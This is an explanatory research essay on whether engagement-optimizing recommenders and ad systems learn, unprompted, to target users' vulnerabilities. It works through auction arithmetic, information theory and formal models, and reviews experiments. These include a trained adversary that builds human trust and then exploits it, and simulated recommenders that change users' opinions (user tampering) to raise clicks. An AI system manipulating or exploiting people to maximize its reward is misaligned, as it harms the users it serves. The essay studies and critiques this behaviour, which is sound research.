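# Do engagement-optimizing recommenders learn to target user vulnerabilities that nobody specified?

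## How feeds and ads are chosen, and what counts as targeting a vulnerability

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a stock too large to look through. Recommender systems order the posts on Facebook and X, line up videos on YouTube and TikTok, and suggest films on Netflix. A closely related system, the ad-delivery system, decides which advertisement fills a free slot on the same screen. Both use recorded behaviour to predict what each person will respond to. Some researchers fear that they also learn to single out people with a gambling problem, an eating disorder, depression or a weakness for scams, although no engineer wrote a rule to do so and no advertiser asked for it. Judging whether that fear is justified requires knowing how these systems work and what "targeting the vulnerable" means, since the phrase can mean at least five different things.

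### Ranking a feed

A platform wants revenue and users who come back, but neither goal helps a computer choose between two videos. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay for lay readers, platforms therefore use engagement, meaning any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes or seconds watched. The platform can measure this for every item within moments of showing it. According to another essay from the institute, engagement also suits the business, because session length and return visits measure the attention a company can sell to advertisers. An engagement optimizer is a system that ranks items by the predicted chance or amount of engagement.

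A recommender uses a log of each user's behaviour to choose what to show them. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. When that person opens the app, a fast, rough search first narrows the available items to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how the person would respond to each one, based on how similar users responded to similar items. Users count as similar mainly because they engaged with the same items. Age and gender help while an account is new but matter less as the log grows.

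The last step turns several predictions into one number. X (2026) publishes the code for its feed, in which a model predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking a post, replying to it, lingering over it and reporting it. The score of a post is

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

and the feed shows the highest scores first, after some adjustments for variety. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights.

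The weights given to likes, retweets and replies can strongly affect which posts rank highest. Twitter (now X) released its weights in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes as the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. A commentator in the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* calculated that, at face value, a like counted for half as much as a retweet and a reply for 27 times as much as a retweet. Suppose a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while a provocation has a 2% chance of each. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 and the provocation 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55, so the provocation ranks well ahead even though far fewer people would like it.

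Engineers choose which user actions count in the ranking, but they no longer specify who responds to what. Facebook's 2010 formula contained its engineers' guesses, such as that photos engage people more than text. The system that replaced it learned these preferences from data, separately for each user. X reports that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its ranking. Platforms employ hundreds of psychologists, but according to the Knight essay, little of their knowledge appears in the ranking itself, which is based on patterns in behaviour. Since these systems receive hardly any instructions about people, it is unremarkable that they have none about gamblers or depressed people.

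A user can click only on the items the model's ranking shows them, and those clicks become training data for the next version of the model. Platforms also include some unfamiliar items to find out whether the user likes them.

The predictions are still poor for individuals. By the Knight essay's figures, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The method works better in aggregate, so a system could send some kind of item disproportionately to a group while misjudging most of its members. People may also respond to a post without wanting to see more like it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (August 2026) reported a study in which X's feed treated outrage as interest.

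### From advertiser to viewer

Both the advertiser and the platform influence who sees an ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides the process into ad creation and ad delivery. During ad creation, the advertiser supplies text and images, chooses an objective (views, clicks or sales), sets a budget and selects an audience. Selecting the audience is called ad targeting. In 2019, Facebook let advertisers target people by more than 1,000 defined attributes. Advertisers could also upload a list of specific people, or request a "lookalike audience" of other people who resemble those on such a list.

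Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which eligible users see an ad. Each time an ad slot opens, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The highest bid does not always win. Instagram tells its users that it computes a "total value score" from the bid, the estimated chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, and a measure of the ad's quality. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar ranking by bids, campaign goals and quality score.

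A simplified case shows the effect of the middle term. A travel agency bids $40 per sale and opens its ad to every adult in the country. The model estimates that Anna has a 0.1% chance of buying and Ben a 0.5% chance. Ignoring quality, the value of showing the ad is the bid times the probability, which is 4 cents for Anna and 20 cents for Ben. If the best rival ad is worth 10 cents for each of them, Ben sees the agency's ad and Anna does not, even though the agency expressed no preference between them. Researchers use the term "skew" for this difference between the people who could see an ad and the people who did.

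A small minority of viewers can drive this process. According to the Knight essay, so few people click on ads that a picture of toenail fungus is a success by the ad engine's measure if one person in a thousand clicks on it, and that measure doesn't include how many people recoiled. Instagram's quality score partly corrects for this by factoring in sensationalized language and whether people hide the ad, but it depends on viewers noticing that something is wrong.

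The platform's role in choosing who sees an ad has grown since 2019. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under Meta's Advantage+ tools, an advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some images and text, and Meta's system decides who sees which version. Meta's developer page *Advantage+ audience* adds that the system may search beyond the audience the advertiser described, within fixed limits such as location, minimum age, language and explicit exclusions. An ad has default targeting if it is open to all adults in a country and the advertiser has excluded none of them.

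The models that deliver ads have also changed. Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) announced a move away from thousands of signals designed by engineers and towards learning directly from each person's engagement and purchases. By August 2026, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), one model condensed thousands of a user's past clicks, views and purchases into a stored numerical profile, and a second weighed that profile against each candidate ad. Nobody has to describe the buyer at any point in this process. Meta attributes 6% more conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook to this change and other improvements.

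### Who is vulnerable

Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, call a person vulnerable when "permanent or momentary psychological characteristics" make it particularly difficult to choose autonomously and to act with full awareness of the consequences. This definition covers both stable traits, such as an anxiety disorder, and temporary states, such as feeling anxious for an evening. A trait shows up in a user's activity log for years, while a state may last only days, and Strümke and colleagues note that researchers have found states harder to recognize from data.

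Vulnerability also depends on context. Strümke and colleagues pair weak impulse control with in-game purchases, the risk-taking of bipolar disorder with online gambling, and low mood with shopping to compensate. Someone with one of these conditions may be in no danger from cooking videos. No single behaviour marks any of these conditions, so a system can react to them only through proxies, which are recorded behaviours that correlate with the unrecorded condition.

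In *Vulnerable by Design*, Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues object to locating the cause of harm in the person. They follow the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who holds that all people are vulnerable, not just certain groups. They argue that dieting videos may not harm most viewers but could harm someone with an eating disorder who is shown too many, and that the recommender causes the excess. The paper relies on theory and earlier studies and offers no new measurements. Its view of vulnerability also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if everyone is vulnerable, it makes no sense to ask whether a system singles out the vulnerable. Still, a researcher who compares only people with and without a diagnosis will miss people whose difficulties the system itself caused.

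Vulnerability can be defined as a lasting or temporary condition, whatever its cause, that makes it unusually hard for a person to choose in their own interest in a given context.

### The Las Vegas example

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a hypothetical example in a 2017 TED talk, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*. People selling plane tickets to Las Vegas used to guess at likely buyers, such as men between 25 and 35 or retired couples. A learning system instead finds what past buyers have in common and looks for it in new people. Tufekci raises the possibility that such a system has learned, without anyone knowing, that tickets are easier to sell to people with bipolar disorder who are about to enter a manic phase, when they tend to overspend and gamble.

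This was a thought experiment. Tufekci named no ad system that had done such a thing and gave no data on who received travel ads. She did report that a computer scientist who had heard the example told her he had detected the onset of mania from social media posts, before clinical symptoms, and had not felt able to publish. Nobody can check his unpublished result, and he designed his model to detect mania, which ad systems are not designed to do. Her premise about spending has better support. Strümke and colleagues quote a 1997 clinical paper that describes compulsive buying as frequent among bipolar patients in a manic phase.

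Tufekci imagined learned targeting, which is unequal delivery to vulnerable people that arises from training on behaviour, with no rule, label or audience that names the vulnerability. In deliberate profiling, by contrast, someone decides to look for the vulnerability. For example, Strümke and colleagues recount a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, about models that identified users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure".

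### Five claims and four sources

The Las Vegas story runs together several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it would mean in the Las Vegas case |
|---|---|
| Unequal exposure | People close to mania see more Las Vegas ads than other adults who could have seen them. |
| Response to linked behaviour | The system raises its prediction after, say, a run of sleepless nights online, which is commoner before mania. |
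| Internal representation | Some quantity inside the model tracks approaching mania itself, through the various forms it takes. |
| Exploitation | The ads reach these people because mania makes them likelier to buy, and the trip harms them. |
| Increased vulnerability | The ads or the trip bring on an episode, or make one worse. |

Any of these can hold without some of the others. If an airline advertises only to young men, and young men gamble more, gamblers will see more of its ads even though no system has learned anything. A simple rule like "show more of whatever this person lingered on" can respond to behaviour linked to depression without representing depression. Complaints about Netflix are a real, though anecdotal, example of the same ambiguity. Users said the pictures advertising its films seemed to match their race, and the company answered that it never asks for race. According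 to the Knight essay, both can be true, because viewing history reflects race to some degree and a system can reconstruct something like the category from it. The complaints can't establish whether Netflix's model represented anything that could be called race or only many separate viewing habits. That would require inspecting the model, and Strümke and colleagues want auditors to have methods for doing so.

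A system exploits a vulnerability if it shows a person items because the vulnerability makes them more likely to respond, and if those items harm them. An ad for a counselling service that reaches depressed people because they click on it meets only the first condition. Strümke and colleagues use "exploitation" more broadly, for any case in which a vulnerable state becomes entangled with what the system optimizes. They imagine a depressed user who lingers on hopeless posts and so receives more of them, through the same process that gives another user increasingly specific taco recipes. The extra posts might deepen the depression, but showing that they made the user more vulnerable requires evidence about the user's health over time, not just a record of the feed. In a stronger version, called user tampering, a recommender changes users' preferences because the changed users are easier to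 engage.

Even unequal exposure, the easiest of the five to observe, has four possible sources. One is the advertiser, who may have chosen it openly or through a lookalike audience built from a list of heavy gamblers. Another is auction prices. Ali and colleagues found in 2019 that changing only the budget altered the share of men who saw an ad, because some groups cost more to reach. If few other companies bid for people who are online at four in the morning, a cheap ad will reach people who can't sleep, whether or not they respond to it.

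The third source is the user's own seeking. People with a gambling problem follow tipsters and look up odds, so a feed that only gave them what they sought would be full of betting content. The fourth source, learned prediction, is the only one that amounts to learned targeting, and it is hard to separate from seeking because the system learns from what people seek. The Knight essay describes most such patterns as joint products of users and algorithms and expresses doubt that researchers can yet observe the feedback loops fully. A fair test would compare two football fans who have shown the same visible interest in betting, one who bets for fun and one who cannot stop, and measure whether the second receives more betting ads at the same auction prices.

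## Why an optimizer could find vulnerabilities without being told

An ad system that has no concept of problem gambling can still learn to send casino ads to problem gamblers if they click on those ads more than other people do and the system records a habit that is more common among them. An invented example shows the arithmetic and how easily the effect disappears when the numbers change.

### A gambling ad and a late-night habit

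Suppose a platform has 100,000 adult users, 1% of whom are at risk of problem gambling. People at risk click on a certain gambling ad 12% of the time, and everyone else clicks on it 1% of the time. The platform has no record of who is at risk, but it does record who uses the app late at night. Late-night users include 60% of the people at risk and 5% of everyone else. Assume that late-night use doesn't affect click rates within either group.

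Late-night users then number 600 from the at-risk group and 4,950 from the others, or 5,550 in all. The chance that one of them is at risk is

600 / 5,550 = 10.8%

and their predicted click rate is

0.108 × 12% + 0.892 × 1% = 2.19%.

Among the other 94,450 users, only 0.4% are at risk, and the predicted click rate is 1.05%.

Now suppose the gambling ad competes with one ad for running shoes, which everyone clicks on 1.5% of the time. If both advertisers bid the same amount per click, the ad with the higher predicted click rate wins each slot, so late-night users get the gambling ad and everyone else gets the shoe ad. The gambling ad therefore reaches 60% of the people at risk and 5% of the rest, a twelvefold difference, even though there is no label for gambling problems in the data, the code or the advertiser's settings.

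About 89% of the people who get the gambling ad are not at risk, and 400 people who are at risk never see it. An auditor who looked only at the ad's audience would find mostly ordinary people who stay up late. But without the at-risk minority's clicks, the ad's late-night click rate would be 1% and the shoe ad would win everywhere. If the gambling ad harms the 600 at-risk people who see it, this is exploitation, and the recommender can produce it using only one fact about each user's bedtime.

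Additional signals improve the prediction. Suppose half of the people at risk and 2% of the others check betting odds several times a day, regardless of whether they stay up late. Then 300 at-risk people and 99 others do both. Three-quarters of this combined group are at risk, and its predicted click rate is 9.3%, which few rival ads could match.

### What the example takes for granted

The effect occurs only if vulnerable people respond sufficiently more than others. If people at risk clicked 5% of the time instead of 12%, the late-night rate would be 1.43% and nobody would see the gambling ad. With the other numbers unchanged, their click rate has to exceed 5.6%. In practice, vulnerable people may not click that often. Someone trying to stop gambling may hide every betting ad, and someone who is depressed may click less on everything.

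The competing ad matters as much. A gap in exposure opens only if the rival ad scores between 1.05% and 2.19%. The gambling ad goes to everyone if the rival scores 1%, and to no one if it scores 3%. A sleep aid that late-night users liked better would displace the gambling ad among those users. If the casino doubles its bid, its ad wins every slot and the gap closes, but every person at risk sees the ad, so equal exposure does not prove that an ad is harmless. In real auctions, many rival ads compete and their scores vary from person to person, so any gap would be a matter of degree.

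The platform also needs enough users for the pattern to be detectable. In the example, late-night users produce about 121 clicks, compared with the 58 expected if they clicked at everyone else's rate. A platform with 1,000 users would have 55 late-night users and get about one click from them, far too few to learn from. The largest platforms can therefore detect rare conditions more easily.

Finally, a reasonably specific proxy has to exist. If a fifth of the people not at risk also stayed up late, the late-night rate would fall to 1.32% and the ad would lose. With no proxy, the system would predict 1.11% for everyone and could not treat people at risk differently.

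### What the data can and cannot reveal

The need for a proxy follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let V be a person's vulnerability, D the data recorded about them, and S any score that a model computes from those data alone. Then

I(V; S) ≤ I(V; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple: anyone who can guess V from the score could make the same guess from the data, by computing the score first. As *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) puts it, processing cannot "create information out of thin air."

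In the gambling example, the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen user is at risk is 0.081 bits. Knowing whether the user stays up late removes 0.016 bits, or a fifth of it. A model of any size can't remove more if this habit is its only input.

Strümke and colleagues apply the theorem to vulnerability. A model can react to a manic phase only if its data contain direct information about it, such as answers to a questionnaire, or indirect information, such as irregular sleep. The model may use such information, but the theorem does not imply that it will. How well real logs reveal depression or addiction is an empirical question.

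The theorem also assumes unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an encrypted message. The message holds the same information as the original text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. The paper therefore defines information relative to the set of models a reader can use, and by that definition processing can increase information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract.

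Four years of clicks may contain signs of approaching mania that a larger recommender model can detect but a simple one cannot. A platform that switches to a larger model could therefore start reacting to a vulnerability without collecting anything new about its users.

### When engagement misreports what people want

Logs may also lack the information to distinguish enjoyment from compulsion. A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a model of online platforms around this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*.

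Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. With probability p, the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay on the platform. They call p the content's "moreishness" and treat the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants.

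The reflective self gains an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it stays interested with probability q. A visit thus begins with a stretch that the user values, lasting 1/(1−q) items on average. The impulsive self then prolongs the visit by p/(1−p) items, each of which costs W. Adding the two parts gives

items watched = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

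net value = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

If the net value is negative, the user stays away. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants to watch five items. Raising only the moreishness has the following effect.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

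As the platform tries increasingly moreish content, the user's visits double in length and then stop. Better content can also double their length, so the platform cannot tell the two cases apart from visit length alone. With p at 0 and q at 0.9, the user also watches ten items, but the net value is 10 instead of 0.

The platform in this model aims to make users happy, not to exploit them, but it wrongly treats time spent as a measure of happiness. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this mistake does little damage if no content strongly tempts users to keep consuming more and all content has roughly equal value.

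The main model does not distinguish vulnerable users from others, but it can easily be extended to do so. Suppose betting clips have a moreishness of 0.2 for most viewers and 0.8 for a man who cannot stop. With the numbers above, most viewers watch 5.25 clips and gain 4.75, while he watches nine and gains 1. A feed that ranks by watch time will therefore favour betting clips more strongly for him than for most viewers, even though he benefits less from them.

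The model probably understates the harm to such a person. In the model, the reflective self knows how weak the impulsive self is and avoids the platform once visits stop being worthwhile, so on average no user ends up worse off than without the platform. People who underestimate their own weakness don't have that protection. The model also leaves out how past consumption changes what a person wants later, which is a central feature of addiction.

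Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that learns such weaknesses from viewing records. Each day it chose one of 1,000 videos for a user. Every video had five features related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each simulated user had matching tastes and weaknesses. The chance of watching a video to the end was

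exp(−a² − b²)

where a is the mismatch between the video and the user's tastes, and b the mismatch between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only a good match with the user's tastes brought a benefit.

A recommender that had information on both sets of traits and maximized completed views succeeded about 77% of the time. One that always picked the video the user would like best succeeded about 46% of the time. On a scale where zero stands for doing something else, users scored about −2.4 with the first recommender and +3 with the second. A recommender that started with no information about the user moved towards the harmful result as it learned. One that started with information about only the user's tastes made users worse off over time as it learned their weaknesses.

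Gorman and Armstrong built much of this result into the simulation. They made weaknesses affect viewing as strongly as tastes and gave the recommender a measure of each video's tricks. They also chose how much the alternative activity was worth, which determines whether a score falls above or below zero. The simulation therefore shows what a system that maximizes viewing does with knowledge of human weaknesses, but not how readily a real system would acquire that knowledge.

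Citing an earlier proof, Gorman and Armstrong argue more generally that behaviour alone cannot separate an irrational person's preferences from their irrationalities. The same log could come from someone who loves cliffhangers or someone who resents being hooked by them. A designer cannot tell these two people apart by collecting more of the same data, and has to add assumptions or other evidence, such as what users report about themselves.

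### When the platform knows what the user will overrate

The harm in those models comes from impulse or irrationality. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can be harmed even if they reason correctly from what they experience, as long as they do not realize how much the platform knows.

In this model, a platform sells products that are either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and users learn about a product by buying it. A bad product eventually disappoints them, but if it is "glossy," some attraction hides the bad news for a time. The paper's examples include mobile games such as Candy Crush, which entice players with sophisticated graphics and early success, then earn money from in-game purchases. The platform charges a price equal to the probability the user currently assigns to the product being good. Each day without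 disappointment raises that probability and therefore the price.

Without extra data, the platform knows no more than the user and offers whatever the user thinks best. With data on similar people, it learns which products will be glossy for this user. For simplicity, only bad products can be glossy in the model, so the platform learns that a glossy product is bad and that the user won't notice for a while. The platform then has a reason to steer the user elsewhere, because disappointment will end the sales, but also a reason to push the product, because the disappointment will come late.

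If the gloss fades quickly, the platform guides users towards better products, and both sides gain on average. If it lasts, the platform's profit rises, but users lose more than the platform gains. Suppose a user gives a product a 50% chance of being good and knows that 40% of bad products start out glossy. If the gloss never fades, the price of a glossy bad product, which is worth nothing, climbs from 0.50 towards 0.71.

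A larger choice of products can make matters worse. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for cases where the gloss lasts a long time, the products look about equally promising to the user, and there are enough of them. With the numbers above, a fifth of products are glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy product to push is 67% with five products and 99% with twenty.

Gloss is a property of a product as it appears to a user, and the model has no separate group of vulnerable people. The model could include such a group if gloss lasted longer for some users than for others. A platform might then help most players find better games while profiting from those who are slow to connect a game with their losses. Acemoglu and colleagues do not analyse that case, but they cite a 2023 model by Liu and others in which shared data let firms identify and exploit people's self-control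 problems.

The result also depends on the users' ignorance. If users treated any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, advertising a product as glossy would put them off, and the platform could not profit from its knowledge.

### Predicting the next response and planning ahead

The platform in the glossiness model looks ahead, so it will offer a product that earns less today because the price will rise later. The ad system in the gambling example is called myopic, or one-step, because it only compares the chances of the next click. A long-horizon system chooses items for their effect on total engagement over many steps, usually through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward.

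In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate why the planning horizon matters with a user called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he saw them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. A system that plans one step ahead therefore doesn't show him any. Over two steps the gain cancels the loss, and from three steps onwards the best strategy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The objective doesn't mention changing Bob's preferences, but changing them produces a higher total.

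A recommender that optimizes only for the next click favours clickbait, but one with a longer horizon may stop recommending it because it erodes trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested longer horizons to reduce clickbait, in work published in 2019. They warn that the same change could also reward recommenders for encouraging addictive use, which takes many steps to establish. This warning is hypothetical, and in 2024 they still considered it an open question whether real recommenders discovered harmful long-term strategies.

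Training a program only on immediate results offers less protection than it seems to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a program two numbers to predict. The best guess for both was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this. The researchers then trained several copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This rewarded programs for results over a longer period, and many began to sacrifice accuracy now for easier predictions later. In a toy news recommender, the same method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

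Companies also run an outer loop when they compare versions of a recommender and keep the one that performs best. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that repeated retraining and tuning could push even one-step systems towards long-term manipulation, if that raises profits. This is plausible, but a company that tests a few versions for several weeks applies much weaker selection than an automated loop with many rounds.

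Some platforms now optimize directly for long-term engagement. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a trial on Kwai's live-streaming feed from July to October 2024, with over 20 million users in the treatment group. Optimizing the long-term value of relationships between viewers and streamers raised revenue by 38.64%. A later trial on the Kuaishou short-video feed raised weekly retention by 0.021%. At Pinterest, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports statistically significant gains from rewarding items for engagement that comes later. These trials show that long-term objectives work commercially, but the higher revenue and retention could come from better recommendations, compulsive use, or both.

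A one-step system could produce the first four of the five effects in the Las Vegas example, beginning with unequal exposure and ending with exploitation. It would form an internal representation of the vulnerability only if doing so improved its predictions. It could also increase someone's vulnerability, but only as a side effect, because its training gives no credit for the extra engagement that follows. A long-horizon system could produce all five effects, and its training would reward making a person more vulnerable whenever that raised later engagement. This is the incentive behind user tampering, which researchers have reproduced in simulation. Planning ahead can also protect people if the harm would drive them away. A system that plans a year ahead gains far more from a gambler who keeps losing a tolerable amount every week than from one who loses everything within a month and closes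 the account.

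## Experiments in which learning systems found human weaknesses

An incentive to use people's weaknesses matters only if a learning system can find them. Researchers have tested this with volunteers in simple games, with simulated readers of political news, and with simulated people who ask a chatbot for advice. In every experiment the researchers chose the system's goal and permitted moves, and in the two simulations they also wrote the rules by which people respond, so how much each system discovered depends on what they left unspecified.

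### Three games against a trained opponent

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer people's choices. They first trained a small neural network on records of people playing a game under ordinary conditions, so that it could predict each player's next choice from the game so far. A second program, the adversary, then played against this network many thousands of times, because training it on people would have taken far more games than volunteers could play. Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever moves led the network to make the choices the researchers wanted. Finally, the adversary played against new people.

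In the bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay if chosen. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, and its goal is to make the player choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* and calculated that 25 rewards per square can be arranged across 100 rounds in about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways.

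Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards.

The adversary had learned to hide the other square's rewards by placing them when the player was likely to pick the target, since players see only the result of the square they pick. It opened with a run of rewards on the target and, once the player had settled there, began placing rewards on the other square. A player who picks the target 90% of the time during this stretch will find only two or three of the other square's 25 rewards. The adversary rewarded the target just often enough to keep the player there, and briefly more often if the player strayed. In one simulated game, the player usually returned to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, and the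 adversary put rewards on the other square at exactly those moments.

The researchers specified the target, the budget of rewards and the possible moves, but not the timing, and they did not mention habits such as returning to a square after a disappointment. However, the experiment measured steering rather than harm, because a player who always chose the same square would have earned 25 cents whichever it was. It also compared players with an even split and had no second group who received randomly placed rewards.

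The adversary's strategy was specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a Q-learner, a standard artificial learner that estimates the value of each option and mostly picks the better one. That adversary got the Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the network fitted to humans only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got the Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same in simulation. Reward schedules designed for the wrong kind of chooser achieved 52% to 53%, less than the 55% achieved by putting the target's rewards first and the other square's last. A system therefore needs records of how people behave to learn such strategies, and large platforms have many of them.

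In the same 2019 paper, Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition based on the bandit task, whose organizers later paired 3,521 people with competing algorithms. One entry, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, gave rewards on the target side at steadily lengthening intervals and suspended the pattern when the player chose the other side. A human designer chose the weakness it targeted, based on an idea about psychology. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* compares such entries with ones based on mathematical models of choice, and Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* reports that well-calibrated models could steer behaviour with surprising accuracy.

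In their second experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues tried to get people to make mistakes. Players had to press a key when they saw a common "go" symbol and hold back when they saw a rare "no-go" symbol. The adversary decided when to show the no-go symbols, which had to make up 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary received no information about the individual player. The researchers fitted the network to data from 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the symbols appeared at random. People tend to slip more as the task wears on, so the adversary moved no-go symbols towards the end. Bunching them all there would have put players on alert, so it spread some across the earlier rounds.

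The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount. The researchers recorded 232 people playing against random repayments, then trained two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and one to make both sides' total earnings equal.

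The profit-seeking adversary, which played against 209 people, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to draw them in. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The researchers had told it to maximize earnings, and it learned on its own to build trust and then exploit it. The fairness-seeking adversary, which played against 155 people, also built trust early but then shared the proceeds. If someone invested 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each side with about 20. The same training method can therefore be used to benefit or exploit people, depending on the objective.

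All three games relied on tendencies that most people share. Dezfouli and colleagues did not check whether players had a gambling problem or any other condition, or report whether some players were much easier to steer than others. Their experiments show that a system can discover how to influence people, but they do not show that it singles out vulnerable people.

### A simulated recommender that changes opinions

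In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, some users can be influenced and others cannot. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click. There are five kinds of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
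|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can harden people's existing beliefs. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages above one. The rule works the same way for right-wing users who see left-wing posts. Centrists do not change. The recommender is not given this rule and only counts the posts shown and clicked from each source.

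The rule gives the recommender an incentive to show users opposing posts. A strong-left user clicks on left-wing posts 40% of the time and right-wing posts 10% of the time, so showing a right-wing post first loses 0.3 expected clicks. If that post raised the user's chance of clicking on each later left-wing post by 10%, a figure chosen here for illustration, the chance would go from 40% to 44%, and the recommender would gain more clicks than it lost if at least eight posts remained. Seven right-wing posts in a row would raise the chance to 75%, the maximum that Kasirzadeh and Evans allowed. The whole session would then bring about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing posts.

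The recommender, trained by Q-learning, found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked. It also used the strategy with four kinds of user that were not in its training.

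Kasirzadeh and Evans built the human weakness into their simulation, so it is not evidence that real people polarize this way. The recommender learned that the weakness existed, which users had it, and how to order posts to exploit it. That is close to learned targeting, although it only had to find one strong effect among three possible recommendations.

The gain in clicks was also modest. A simple comparison program got a similar number by choosing posts at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the source that had brought the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on manipulation even though an alternative got nearly as many clicks. The result also implies that a company could give up this kind of manipulation without losing many clicks. However, the comparison is imperfect because random posts polarize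 some users by accident.

### Why common designs leave the route open

Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that such manipulation is possible for most recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. They use a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to the quantities it affects. Arrows lead from a recommendation to the user's opinions, from those opinions to later clicks, and from clicks to the reward. If changing someone's opinions raises the reward, training can teach the system to change them.

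The opinions never appear in the system's data. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she likes politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next.

Designers cannot easily remove any of these arrows. What people read affects what they think, whatever the software does. Opinions affect clicks, and a recommender that ignored clicks would have nothing to learn from. Several remedies that researchers had proposed for a related problem, in which a program alters its own scoring rule, therefore cannot be used here. They require that the hidden quantity, in this case users' opinions, leave no trace in the data the program observes, but clicks reflect those opinions.

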